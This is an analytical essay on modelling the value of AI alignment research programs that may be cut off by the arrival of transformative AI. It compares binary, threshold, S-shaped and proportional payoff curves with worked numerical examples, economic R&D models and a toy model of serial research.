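# All-or-nothing and partial payoffs in models of alignment research that must finish before advanced AI arrives

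## What a deadline model contains and where the payoff assumption enters

A funder of AI safety research may have to choose between two proposals. One group asks for twenty years to develop a mathematical theory of how to build an AI system whose goals stay fixed on what its designers intended. Another asks for three years to build better tools for catching AI systems when they misbehave. The finished theory would be worth far more than the tools, but nobody knows whether AI capable of transforming the world will arrive in two years or in fifty, and a theory finished after that may be of no use. Deadline models are simple probability calculations for such choices. They combine what a piece of research would be worth with the chance that it is finished in time.

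Both proposals belong to alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers and users intend, and how to check that they do. The theory program is a slow ambitious agenda, one that takes a long time to complete but would be very valuable if completed. The engineering program is a fast incremental agenda, which yields smaller results soon.

Both groups are racing against the arrival of transformative AI. In his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord loosely defines this as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He picks that point because plans that mature after it "are likely to be significantly disrupted". Wiblin, summarising an interview with Ord for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in August 2026, calls it "the deadline for alignment".

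### The parts of the model

The deadline, T, is the uncertain date of transformative AI. Modellers usually count a result after T as worthless, which is a stronger assumption than Ord's "significantly disrupted", and some models relax it. The completion time, D, is the number of years a program needs to reach its stated goal, which is twenty for the theorists and three for the engineers. The survival probability is the chance that the deadline has not arrived by a given date, so the theorists' chance of finishing in time is the survival probability at year twenty. The last part is the payoff curve, which gives the value of a given amount of progress when the deadline arrives.

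Disputes about when AI will arrive concern the survival probability. The payoff curve is a separate assumption, so two funders with identical forecasts can rank the two proposals differently if they assume different curves.

To value a program, a modeller works out how far it would have got by each possible deadline date, reads the value of that progress off the payoff curve, and averages these values, weighted by the probability of each date. If an unfinished program is worth nothing, this average equals the value of the finished program times the survival probability at D.

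Ord's example of the short form is a book, which takes about five years to have real impact, counting planning, writing, publishing delays and the time readers take to act on it. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so a book project keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. The calculation assumes that a half-written book is worth nothing, which seems fair. That assumption fits less well for some of the other work on Ord's list that is slow to have an impact, such as founding a research field or training promising students, because people start to be useful long before the work is finished.

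In this basic model, a finished result also has the same value whatever its date. Ord thinks this is too simple because AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which makes direct work more valuable now. He judges that in some cases this effect matters more than the chance of missing the deadline.

### A constant yearly chance of arrival

The running example assumes that transformative AI arrives at a constant rate of 0.1 per year, meaning that the chance of arrival in any short period is 0.1 times the period's length in years. The average wait is then ten years, and the survival probability at year t is e^(−0.1t). The engineers, who need three years, have a 74% chance of finishing in time, and the theorists, who need twenty, have a 14% chance.

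A constant rate makes the algebra easy because the forecast doesn't depend on how much time has already passed. If ten years go by without transformative AI, the average remaining wait is still ten years, and a new three-year program still has a 74% chance of finishing before it arrives.

These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast, and both the rate and the shape of the distribution are artificial. Ord's median date is 2038, and his 80% interval (with a 10% chance of an earlier date and 10% of a later one) runs from 3 to 100 years. These figures imply an average arrival rate of about 3.5% a year over the first three years, about 6.5% a year from then until 2038, and less than 2% a year over the decades after that. No constant rate reproduces this pattern. One chosen to match Ord's median would give an 80% interval of roughly 2 to 40 years, with far too little weight on very long waits.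 Ord argues that everyone's forecast should have roughly the same shape as his, with an early peak and a long tail.

Forecasters also disagree about the dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, give early dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all expect that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive during 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. The running illustration gives transformative AI about an 11% chance of arriving over the same period of roughly fourteen months.

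The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May of that year, provides a forecast at the long end. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. Together, these answers put more than half of the probability on this happening after 2050 or never.

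The two groups are dating different milestones, but I­t is hard to explain much of the gap that way.

The institute asked about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Lifland and colleagues set a higher bar for ability, requiring AI to be better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks.

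Timing explains more, because the survey closed half a year before METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimated in November 2026 that progress at the AI company Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical pace. That estimate was the biggest influence on the AI Futures dates. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), outsiders cannot check it properly because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally contradict the short forecasts. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) challenges the late dates. It scored forecasts against the previous eighteen months of progress and found that experts had underestimated the pace and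 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) had underestimated it even more.

Under the short forecasts, even the three-year program may well finish too late, but under the expert survey, the twenty-year program would more likely than not finish in time. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, rejects both plans that assume the crucial events come after 2027 and plans that fail if those events take longer. He also points out that a deliberate slowdown by companies or governments would push the dates back. A deadline model normally leaves out such a slowdown and treats T as something the funder cannot change.

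### Four payoff curves

A binary payoff assigns full value to a finished research program and none to an unfinished one. The usual example is a bridge, which carries no traffic if its last span is missing.

A graded payoff is any curve that gives some value to unfinished work. The simplest is the proportional payoff, under which a program that is 40% done has 40% of its full value. A tetanus vaccination campaign works this way. Tetanus does not spread from person to person, so each course of vaccine protects only the person who receives it, and a campaign that stops halfway has done about half the good.

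A threshold payoff gives nothing below a set level of progress and full value at or above it. For example, a learner driver who needs 43 correct answers out of 50 to pass a theory test gets nothing for 42 and no extra reward for 50. A binary payoff is a threshold payoff where the required level is completion.

An S-shaped payoff is flat at low progress, steep in the middle and flat again at high progress. Measles vaccination comes close to this if the aim is to keep outbreaks out of a town. While few people are immune, an infected visitor will almost certainly start an outbreak. At intermediate coverage, each extra dose makes an outbreak much less likely, and at high coverage further doses change little. The shape depends partly on which benefit is measured. If the town counted protected individuals instead of outbreaks, the payoff would be much closer to proportional.

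The table shows the share of full value on each curve at different levels of progress. The 60% threshold and the S-shape (3p² − 2p³, where p is progress from 0 to 1) are illustrations.

| Progress at the deadline | Binary | Proportional | Threshold at 60% | S-shaped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.84 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

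Many research programs probably fall between binary and proportional payoffs, with some results useful along the way but much of the value coming only at the end. In a model, the partial-credit share, w, is the fraction of a program's value that accrues in proportion to progress, while the rest accrues only on completion. If w is 0.4, a half-finished program has 0.2 of its full value, and one just short of completion has almost 0.4. Setting w to 0 gives the binary payoff, and setting it to 1 gives the proportional one.

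Progress is harder to measure on a theory than on a bridge, where an engineer can count the spans left to build. A theorist eleven years into a twenty-year program may not know whether the remaining problem is easy or impossible, so any figure for p is partly a guess.

### One program, the whole field, and the final outcome

"All or nothing" can be an assumption about one program, about the alignment field as a whole, or about how the arrival of transformative AI turns out. These assumptions are easy to confuse.

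At the program level, the payoff assumption determines how much the theorists' notes are worth if the deadline arrives in year eleven. Progress here means progress toward the program's own goal. The notes might contain lemmas that other researchers can use, or they might be useless unless the program is finished.

A theorem and a monitoring tool have no natural unit in common, so modellers use a shared safety level, S, to compare what different agendas contribute to making AI safe. S runs from 0 to 1. Every rise in S may be worth something, or only a rise that carries the field past the level at which AI is safe enough. Suppose the field stands at 0.5 and needs 0.8, and the engineers finish on time and add 0.05. Their program is a complete success by its own standard, but under a field-level threshold it achieves nothing unless other work closes the remaining gap, because 0.55 is still below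 0.8.

The outcome after the deadline may also be all or nothing, if humanity either keeps control of advanced AI or loses it for good. Partial research can still be valuable in that case because it can change the odds, just as a seat belt is worth wearing even though a driver either survives a crash or dies in it. If raising S from 0.5 to 0.55 lifted the chance of keeping control from 40% to 42% (again an illustration), the research would have graded value even though only two outcomes are possible. To establish a field-level threshold, someone would also have to argue that the chance of a good outcome barely moves until S reaches a certain level.

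Relaxing the all-or-nothing assumption for programs and relaxing it for the field can push the funder's ranking in opposite directions. Credit for unfinished programs tends to help the theorists, because the deadline is more likely to interrupt their program. Credit for small rises in the shared safety level tends to help the engineers, who can deliver a small rise soon but could not get the field over a high threshold by themselves. A funder who thinks partial progress counts therefore still has to ask whether it counts within programs, for the field as a whole, or both. A ranking reversal occurs when a new payoff curve alone changes which agenda has the higher expected value, while the forecast, the completion times and the value of each finished program stay the same. Not every new curve causes a reversal, because an agenda that is far enough ahead under one assumption can stay ahead under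 the others.

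## What one program is worth if the deadline may cut it off

A funder needs a value for each program before comparing the theorists with the engineers. Suppose a finished program is worth 1, work starts today and progress is steady. If transformative AI arrives in year T, a program that takes D years has by then completed a fraction p = min(T/D, 1) of its work. The theorists, who need twenty years, are 55% done if the deadline falls in year eleven and finished if it falls in year twenty or later. In the running example, the arrival rate r is 0.1 per year, and the survival probability (the chance that transformative AI has not arrived by year t) is e^(−rt).

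Under a binary payoff, the program's expected value is the survival probability at year D, e^(−rD). Under a threshold payoff, the program has to be only a fraction q done, which happens in year qD, so its expected value is e^(−rqD). If half a theory were as good as a whole one, the theorists would need only ten years, and the expected value of their program would rise from 0.14 to 0.37.

The proportional payoff counts whatever work is finished before the deadline, so a modeller can divide the program into pieces and value each one separately. The theorists complete 5% of their program every year. They have a 90% chance of completing the first 5% before the deadline and a 14% chance of completing the last 5%. Multiplying each of the twenty pieces by its chance of completion and adding the results gives 0.41. This is slightly too low because it leaves out work done in a year that the deadline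 cuts short. As the pieces get smaller, the total approaches the average survival probability over the program's planned life, which is (1 − e^(−rD))/(rD), or 0.43 for the theorists.

### The value of each milestone

The same method works for any payoff curve. When the deadline arrives, a program is worth the sum of what its completed milestones have added. Its expected value is therefore

v₁S(t₁) + v₂S(t₂) + … + vₙS(tₙ),

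where v is the value that a milestone adds, t is the date when the program reaches it and S(t) is the survival probability at that date. For a smooth payoff curve, the sum becomes an integral.

A binary payoff puts all the value on the last milestone, a threshold payoff puts it all on the milestone at q, and a proportional payoff spreads it evenly. With a partial-credit share of w, the program is worth w times its proportional value plus (1 − w) times its binary value. If w is 0.4, the theorists' program is worth 0.25. Under the S-shaped curve 3p² − 2p³, which concentrates the value around the middle of the program, it is worth 0.41.

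The table shows the expected value of programs of three lengths at an arrival rate of 0.1. Like the other numbers here, these are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Completion time | Binary | Proportional | Threshold at one half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | 0.741 | 0.864 | 0.861 |
| 10 years | 0.368 | 0.632 | 0.607 |
| 20 years | 0.135 | 0.432 | 0.368 |

Switching from a binary to a proportional payoff raises the value of the engineers' three-year program by about 17%, but it more than triples the value of the theorists' twenty-year program. The binary payoff multiplies a program's full value by the chance that its last milestone beats the deadline, while the proportional payoff uses the average chance across all its results. In the three-year program, even the last milestone has a 74% chance, so the average is not much higher. In the twenty-year program, the chance falls from nearly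 100% for the first results to 14% for the last, so the average is more than three times the final figure.

As programs get longer, the lowest chance becomes a smaller fraction of the average. A forty-year program would be worth 0.02 under a binary payoff and 0.25 under a proportional one, a factor of 13. But the absolute difference peaks at about 0.30 for programs of around eighteen years, then shrinks because very long programs are worth little under either payoff.

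The proportional payoff gives slightly more than a threshold at one half in every row, even though the average milestone also lies halfway through the program. The survival probability falls fastest at the start, so moving credit from the halfway point to earlier milestones adds more value than moving it to later ones removes. But a threshold payoff isn't always the harsher assumption. For the theorists, any threshold below about 42% is worth more than proportional credit.

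By the same calculation, the theorists work for an average of 8.6 years before they finish or the deadline arrives. Under a proportional payoff, each year of work produces a twentieth of the full value, whatever the forecast, because a nearer deadline reduces the funder's spending and the expected results by the same proportion. Under a binary payoff, the funder expects to pay for 8.6 years of work for a 14% chance of a theory.

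The milestone sum does not require a constant arrival rate. If we interpolate at constant rates between the dates in Ord's forecast, which has its median in 2038, a twenty-year program has a value of about 0.43 under a binary payoff and 0.63 under a proportional one. The interpolation is crude, and a forecast with more weight in the years just after 2038 would lower both values. The proportional value is only about one and a half times the binary one, compared with more than three times in the running illustration, because the forecast's long tail makes the survival probability fall slowly after 2038. The theorists' final milestones are therefore not much riskier than those in the middle.

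### Progress in random stages

Research often has to pass through stages of uncertain length. *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* uses drug development as an example. A drug has to get through each phase of clinical trials before its developer can apply for approval, and it earns nothing until regulators approve it.

Suppose the theorists' program has four stages that take five years each on average, and that a stage in progress is equally likely to finish in the next month however long it has run. Each stage finishes at a rate of 0.2 per year, while the deadline arrives at a rate of 0.1 per year. The chance that the first stage finishes before the deadline is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or two thirds. If it does, the next stage has the same chance, because neither rate depends on how much time has passed. The chances of completing at least one, two, three and four stages are therefore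 0.667, 0.444, 0.296 and 0.198.

If only the last stage has value, the program is worth 0.198. If each stage adds a quarter of the full value, the program is worth 0.401, the average of the four stages' chances of being finished before the deadline. With steady progress over twenty years, the values were 0.135 and 0.432, so making the stage lengths random raises the all-or-nothing value and lowers the partial one.

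The binary value rises because an early finish adds more to the theorists' chance of beating the deadline than an equally late finish takes away. Finishing five years early would raise that chance from 14% to 22%, while finishing five years late would lower it only to 8%. Random timing also helps the graded value, but the program now loses credit for any stage still in progress at the deadline. If every stage took exactly five years, that loss would reduce the graded value from 0.432 to 0.333. Random timing brings it back up to 0.401.

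### Sudden breakthroughs

Now suppose the theory depends on a single insight that takes twenty years to arrive on average but is equally likely to come in any month until it does. Its rate of arrival is 0.05 per year, which gives it a one in three chance of coming before the deadline. This is much higher than the 14% for steady progress because the insight has a 22% chance of coming within the first five years, when transformative AI probably hasn't arrived.

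A graded payoff adds nothing to this program's value, because the program produces no partial results before the insight that completes it. The value is one third whichever payoff curve the funder chooses. The table compares programs that all take twenty years on average but have different numbers of equal stages.

| Number of stages | Only the last stage pays | Each stage pays an equal share |
| --- | --- | --- |
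| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.198 | 0.401 |
| 20 | 0.149 | 0.426 |
| Steady progress | 0.135 | 0.432 |

Lumpy progress and a binary payoff are therefore different assumptions. A bridge goes up steadily but has a binary payoff. A program of four sudden insights makes lumpy progress, but its payoff is graded if each insight is useful by itself.

People who defend an all-or-nothing model of theoretical research may be assuming that progress comes suddenly or that the payoff is binary. The observation that mathematical insights tend to come suddenly supports only the first assumption. To justify the second, they would also have to argue that the early insights are useless without the later ones. Someone who wants to credit the theorists for eleven years of work has to point to something those years produced, because effort alone doesn't count as progress.

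### Economic models of research that pays only on success

Economists have long studied research that yields nothing until it succeeds. Their models usually have no deadline for the whole field, and r is a discount rate, the rate at which a reward loses value with each year of delay. The algebra is the same if the arrival rate is constant. A result in year t keeps a fraction e^(−rt) of its value, whether the rest is lost to impatience or to the chance that the deadline has already passed. Future costs are multiplied by the same fraction if the funder stops paying at the deadline. A funder who also discounts for delay can add the two rates.

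The equivalence doesn't hold if the deadline is a known date. *Optimal Dynamic R&D Programs* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) discusses earlier models in which the prize vanishes on a fixed date. In one of them, by Jennifer Reinganum, spending rises over time only because of the fixed date. Without it, a firm waiting for a breakthrough that is equally likely at every step would face the same decision every day and keep its spending constant.

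One of Grossman and Shapiro's own models closely resembles the four-stage program. A firm must complete a series of equally difficult tasks in order, and it receives a prize only after the last one. If we ignore costs, each remaining task multiplies the program's value by q/(r + q), where q is now the rate at which the firm completes a task. With the numbers used above, this factor is two thirds, so the program is worth 0.198 at the start, 0.296, 0.444 and 0.667 after the first, second and third tasks, and 1 at the end. Each task adds more value than the one before. Grossman and Shapiro show that this also holds when working faster costs more, and that the firm should then work harder as it nears the prize.

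In this model, a half-finished program is worth 0.444 to someone who can continue it, but it would be worth nothing if the deadline arrived that day. A funder deciding whether to renew the theorists' grant needs the first number, the value of continuing. The payoff curve gives the second, the value of what is left if nobody can continue. The fact that a program has become much more promising is therefore not an argument against a binary payoff.

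The binary value rises when the stages are random. Grossman and Shapiro similarly prove that a project of uncertain difficulty is worth more than one of known difficulty that requires the same amount of progress on average. Adding more uncertainty doesn't always raise the value further, because it can delay the bad news that would have led the firm to quit and save its money.

The option to quit is central to *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (Roberts and Weitzman, 1981). In its main model, a project yields a benefit only if the funder completes every stage. But each stage reveals more about how large that benefit would be, and the funder can stop at any point. A project can therefore be worth continuing even if its expected benefit is less than the remaining cost, because the funder can stop if the benefit looks too small. In the case that Roberts and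 Weitzman solve exactly, it can be worth continuing with an expected benefit of zero, provided that the standard deviation of the benefit is more than about 1.25 times the expected remaining cost.

The simple formulas above count only benefits. A funder who multiplied the value of a finished theory by 0.14 and then subtracted twenty years of salaries would be too pessimistic, because the deadline may end the spending early and the funder can too.

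Roberts and Weitzman also describe projects whose stages are optional. A company can launch a new product without any more market research, although it will know less about how well the product will sell. If it stops the research early, it can still receive the whole benefit, rather than the fraction it would get under a proportional payoff, but it takes a bigger gamble on the size of that benefit. Roberts and Weitzman think most real projects contain both optional and necessary stages.

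They treat sudden breakthroughs separately. Their classification has one distinction for whether a project must be complete before it yields any benefit, and another for whether news about its benefits arrives gradually or in jumps. These jumps are in the expected benefit, not in the amount of work completed, so the match with lumpy progress is only partial. But they too separate how research unfolds from when it yields benefits.

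*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu 2026) presents a model closer to the single-insight program. A researcher comes up with approaches to a problem and divides effort among them. A sound approach produces a breakthrough at a rate λ, and a flawed one never does. The breakthrough is worth 1, and progress short of it is worth nothing. If the difficulty of the problem is known, a single approach is worth ν₀λ/(r + λ) before costs, where ν₀ is the initial chance that it is sound. Suppose the theorists' approach has a 50% chance of being sound and, if it is, takes twenty years on average. With r = 0.1, their program is worth 0.5 × 1/3, or about 0.17.

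Eleven years without a breakthrough would reduce the chance that the approach is sound from 50% to 37%, and the value of continuing would fall to 0.12. Each unsuccessful year makes this program less promising because it is evidence against the approach, and nothing short of success would be evidence for it. The value of the four-stage program, by contrast, rises as the theorists complete stages.

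In this model, the researcher still learns from failure. When the difficulty is unknown, a failed attempt may mean that the approach is flawed or that the whole problem is hard. If a second approach also fails, the whole problem is more likely to be hard, and the first failure becomes weaker evidence against the first approach. Wu shows that the researcher should therefore sometimes return to an approach they had set aside. These lessons help the researcher decide what to try next, but they are worth nothing if the search ends before a breakthrough.

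The arrival rate can also change how the researcher works, which the simple formulas ignore. Wu finds that when difficulty is known and thinking up each new approach has a fixed cost, a small increase in time pressure makes a very patient researcher give up on approaches sooner. When time pressure is already heavy, a further increase makes the researcher stay with each approach longer, because putting off the cost of a new one becomes more attractive.

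Assuming that a breakthrough is equally likely every month is extreme. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, criticises existing models of research races because a firm's accumulated knowledge doesn't affect its behaviour, and develops a model in which it does. Such knowledge could make the theorists more likely to succeed in year twelve than in year two. But knowledge alone would not change a binary payoff, because better prospects in year twelve are worth nothing if the deadline arrives in year eleven.

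To change the payoff, someone has to find a use for the unfinished work or a way to reward it. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) considers one way to reward unfinished work in a two-stage patent race: granting patents for intermediate results. A firm could then earn something from the first stage even if it never completed the second.

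## How partial credit can put the slow agenda first

Suppose the funder can back only one of the two groups and values the finished theory at 100 and the finished tools at 30. The theorists still need twenty years and the engineers three, and transformative AI still arrives at a rate of 0.1 per year. Each program earns credit only for progress toward its own goal. These numbers are illustrative.

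Under a binary payoff, the theorists' program is worth 13.5 (100 times a 13.5% chance of finishing) and the engineers' is worth 22.2 (30 times 74%), so the funder should back the engineers. Under a proportional payoff, the theorists' program is worth 43.2 and the engineers' is worth 25.9, so the funder should back the theorists instead.

With proportional credit, the theorists produce 5 units of value a year, half as much as the engineers. But on average they keep going for 8.6 years, while the engineers stop after 2.6.

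The theorists therefore win only because the engineers have nothing more to do after year three. If the engineers could follow their first program with five more of the same length and value, the six together would be worth 72 under a binary payoff and 83 under a proportional one, more than the theorists' work in both cases. The engineers would also be the better choice if the funder were short of money for salaries, because they produce more per year of work under either payoff. The example fits a funder who has few good fast projects to choose from. That may be realistic, since engineers presumably build the most useful tools first and a second set would be worth less.

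### How much partial credit the theorists need

The theorists' program can rank first without full proportional credit. With a partial-credit share of w, their program is worth 13.5 + 29.7w and the engineers' program is worth 22.2 + 3.7w. The two are equal when w is about one third. A funder could think that 60% of the theory's value depends on finishing it (w = 0.4) and still prefer the theorists.

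If each agenda gains its full value once a fraction q of its work is done, the theory is worth 100e^(−2q) and the tools 30e^(−0.3q). These are equal when q = ln(100/30)/1.7, or about 0.71. The theory is worth more if it becomes fully useful within about fourteen years, so that the last six years of work add nothing essential.

If the arrival rate doubles to 0.2, the average wait falls to five years. The binary values drop to 1.8 for the theorists and 16.5 for the other agenda, and the proportional values drop to 24.5 and 22.6. Proportional payoffs therefore still put the theorists first, but narrowly. To come first, the theorists now need a partial-credit share of at least 88% or a threshold no higher than 35%.

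| Payoff curve | Theory, rate 0.1 | Tools, rate 0.1 | Theory, rate 0.2 | Tools, rate 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binary | 13.5 | 22.2 | 1.8 | 16.5 |
| Threshold at one half | 36.8 | 25.8 | 13.5 | 22.2 |
| S-shaped | 40.6 | 25.9 | 19.8 | 22.4 |
| Proportional | 43.2 | 25.9 | 24.5 | 22.6 |

At the lower rate, the theorists lead under every curve in the table except the binary one, but at the higher rate they lead only under the proportional one. The S-shaped curve gives little credit for a program's first few years, and with an average wait of five years, the theorists may get only those years.

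### When a reversal is possible

A funder can check whether the payoff curve matters at all before arguing about its shape. With a constant arrival rate r, a change of curve can reverse the ranking only if

1 < (value of slow program / value of fast program) < e^(r × difference in completion times).

In the example, the ratio of values is 100/30, or 3.33. This is below the upper limit of e^(0.1 × 17), or 5.47, so a reversal is possible.

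The proof compares the programs milestone by milestone. If the payoff curve gives a share m of the full value to a milestone a fraction x of the way through each program, the theorists reach that milestone in year 20x and the engineers in year 3x. It adds 100m × e^(−2x) to the value of the theory program and 30m × e^(−0.3x) to the value of the tools program. The theorists' amount is 3.33/e^(1.7x) times the engineers', and the divisor e^(1.7x) rises from 1 to 5.47 as x goes from 0 to 1.

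If the theory were worth more than 5.47 times as much as the tools, the theorists would be ahead at every milestone. They would then be ahead under every payoff curve too, because a program's expected value is the sum over its milestones. The engineers would be ahead in all these cases if the theory were worth less than the tools. Between these limits, the theorists are ahead at early milestones and behind at late ones, so the ranking depends on how much value the curve assigns to each milestone. In the example, the engineers overtake the theorists at x = 0.71, so a threshold at that level makes the programs equal.

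A slow program that wins under a binary payoff also wins under every other payoff curve, because the binary payoff puts all the value on the last milestone, where the slow program is at its greatest disadvantage.

The proof assumes that progress is steady, that more progress never lowers the payoff, and that both programs have the same payoff curve. The last assumption may well be wrong, because half a set of monitoring tools is probably more useful than half a proof. A funder who gave the tools proportional credit and the theory none would compare 25.9 with 13.5.

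Some changes of curve may not reverse the ranking even when the ratio is between the limits. Switching from a binary to a proportional payoff reverses it only if the theory is worth between 2.0 and 5.47 times as much as the tools. At an arrival rate of 0.2, that range is 3.06 to 30, and the example's ratio of 3.33 is near the bottom.

If the two values stay at 100 and 30, switching from binary to proportional payoffs reverses the ranking only when the arrival rate is between about 0.07 and 0.23 per year, or an average wait of about four and a half to fourteen years. If the average wait is longer, the theorists rank first under both payoffs, and if it is shorter, the engineers do.

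Some of the published forecasts fall outside this range. The rough interpolation of Ord's forecast gave a twenty-year program a 43% chance of finishing in time. The theory would then be worth at least 43 under any payoff curve, which is more than the tools would be worth even if the engineers were certain to finish. At the other end, the AI Futures forecasters give at least a 35% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If that is the deadline and the same yearly rate continues afterwards, the rate is at least 0.37, and the engineers lead by 18.1 to 13.5 even under a proportional payoff. In this example, a funder with either forecast could ignore the choice between binary and proportional credit, and the choice matters most to people whose forecasts lie in between.

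### The value of saving a year

Funders often have to decide which of two existing programs to speed up. Suppose a grant shortens a program slightly by making every stage of it a little faster. Under a binary payoff, the gain per year saved is r times the program's value, or 1.35 for the theorists and 2.22 for the engineers. Under a proportional payoff, it is the difference between the program's proportional and binary values, divided by its completion time. This comes to 1.49 for the theorists and 1.23 for the engineers, so the ranking reverses here too. (These are rates for small savings. Saving a whole year would gain slightly more in each case.)

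Switching to partial credit nearly halves the engineers' gain from speed and slightly raises the theorists'. When every stage speeds up, the last milestone comes forward by the full amount of time saved, but the halfway milestone comes forward by only half as much. Credit for earlier milestones therefore reduces the benefit of speed. The theorists' gain still rises because the deadline is almost three times as likely to fall in year ten as in year twenty, so a month saved in the middle of their program helps more than a month saved at the end.

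The theorists' program is worth more as a whole once the partial-credit share reaches about a third, but the theorists gain more than the engineers from a year saved only once it reaches about 77%. A funder who believed the share was one half should choose the theorists if only one program could exist. If both were going ahead anyway, the same funder should pay to speed up the engineers, provided that saving a year costs the same in each program. At an arrival rate of 0.2, the engineers gain more from a year saved even under a fully proportional payoff (2.03 versus 1.14), although the theorists' program is still worth slightly more as a whole.

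An earlier start helps differently because it brings every milestone forward by the same amount. Under a proportional payoff, the gain per year is r times the program's whole value, or 4.3 for the theorists and 2.6 for the engineers. Starting a long program earlier is worth almost three times as much as shortening it by the same amount.

Saving a year is unlikely to cost the same in both programs. The engineering program could probably do it by hiring more people, because they can build and test different tools at once. Some theoretical work may take just as long no matter how many people the funder hires.

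### Research that more people cannot speed up

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its theoretical work on alignment, described an extreme case in 2022. In his toy model, aligning advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can divide 900 of these into five-year pieces and work on them at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four chunks that can run side by side but take 25 years each, no matter how many people are available.

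Soares was arguing against researchers who speed up AI development and justify it by the alignment progress they make along the way. If advanced AI is 26 years off, he wrote, bringing it forward by two years is "a death sentence", even if the world gets all 900 divisible person-years in exchange. The field can finish everything in 26 years, but in 24 it can finish only the divisible work and 24 of the 25 years in each chunk, or 996 of the 1,000 person-years. Losing the two years eliminates all the value under a binary payoff, but would eliminate only 0.4% of it if value were proportional to person-years.

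The gap is similarly large when the deadline is uncertain. At the running example's arrival rate, the field has an 8% chance of getting the 25 years it needs, so the binary value is 0.08. If value is instead proportional to person-years completed, the expected value is 0.74. It is this high because 180 people on the divisible work and one on each chunk would complete 92% of the total in the first five years.

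Soares said that his real view was more complicated, and his numbers are guesses. But research in other fields also has steps that have to happen in order. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. He thinks these limits can change, since better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let people test more ideas at once. By the same reasoning, a 25-year chunk might shrink to 15 years. Trammell thinks researchers have barely studied how strong these limits are.

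Extra people could also try different approaches. Soares doubted this would help much. He had noticed that talented newcomers to alignment usually pursued their own directions and rarely sped up anyone else's work, and he worried that every direction might take about thirty years. Commenters replied that some directions might succeed much sooner than others, so a field pursuing enough of them would have a good chance of early success.

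The disagreement has a large effect on a binary payoff. If every approach takes exactly thirty years, the chance of beating the deadline is 5%, whether the field pursues one approach or ten. If each takes thirty years on average but could succeed at any time, independently of the others, one approach has a 25% chance of beating the deadline, and ten have a 77% chance of producing at least one success in time. Most of that gain would disappear if no approach could succeed in under twenty years, because the chance could then not exceed 14%, however many approaches the field pursued.

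### What person-years fail to measure

The 99.6% in Soares's example is a share of the labour, and it measures the value of the unfinished work only if each person-year adds the same value. An earlier exchange about serial research shows what a count of labour can miss. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky (2013) thought the most likely reason for failing to build "Friendly AI" (AI whose goals are good for humanity) was the long sequence of research steps needed for a theory of stable self-improvement. He expected unfriendly AI to need less sequential work, because its builders could combine many separate pieces. Economic growth would therefore speed up unfriendly AI more than it sped up the theory, so he suggested that slower growth might be good news.

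In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Wei Dai supposed that unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and Friendly AI takes 2,000, and that the world currently does 10 units a year on the first and 1 on the second. Unfriendly AI then arrives in 100 years with no economic growth, but in about 35 if both efforts grow by 5% a year. Wei Dai worried that this leaves much less time for something to change the balance between the two efforts.

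In both of his scenarios, the Friendly AI researchers have done 100 of their 2,000 units of work when the deadline arrives. Any payoff curve that depends only on units of work therefore gives the same value in both. But if the theory included a part that required fifty years of sequential work, researchers could finish it only in the world without growth.

The order of the work also matters. Soares's example assumes that the divisible work can start at once. One commenter on his post noted that engineering often speeds up dramatically in wartime, which suggests that large numbers of people can share it. Another replied that alignment was not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knew how to do it even in principle, and that engineers could help in large numbers once someone had invented a framework. If the 900 divisible person-years have to wait for the 25-year chunks, the field will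 have done 96 of its 1,000 person-years by year 24 instead of 996, even though the theorists will have made the same progress in both cases.

One commenter raised a different objection to Soares, accepting that a comprehensive theory of alignment would take a long time but questioning whether success required one. The commenter suggested that a non-rigorous "craft" might be good enough for AI up to some level of capability, and that AI systems aligned that way might help with the next level.

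If so, a binary payoff is wrong for the whole 1,000 person-year project. But this objection supports the theorists less than it seems to. By Soares's rule of thumb, work close to the observed behaviour of current systems is the easiest to divide, and a practical craft would probably come from that same work. Most of the credit would then go to the 900 divisible person-years, which look more like the engineers' work. The theorists' unfinished chunks would deserve credit only if people practising the craft could use them.

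Soares's account of how theoretical fields develop gives a reason to doubt that unfinished theories could earn much partial credit. He thinks that mathematics and physics often advance by building on concepts that are subtly wrong. A new generation learns the subject through those concepts, understands the problem well enough to see their flaws, and replaces them. If alignment theory develops this way, the insight that corrects its concepts may come only in the last few years of a chunk of research, and a theory that is 96% complete by years worked could still rest on the wrong concepts.

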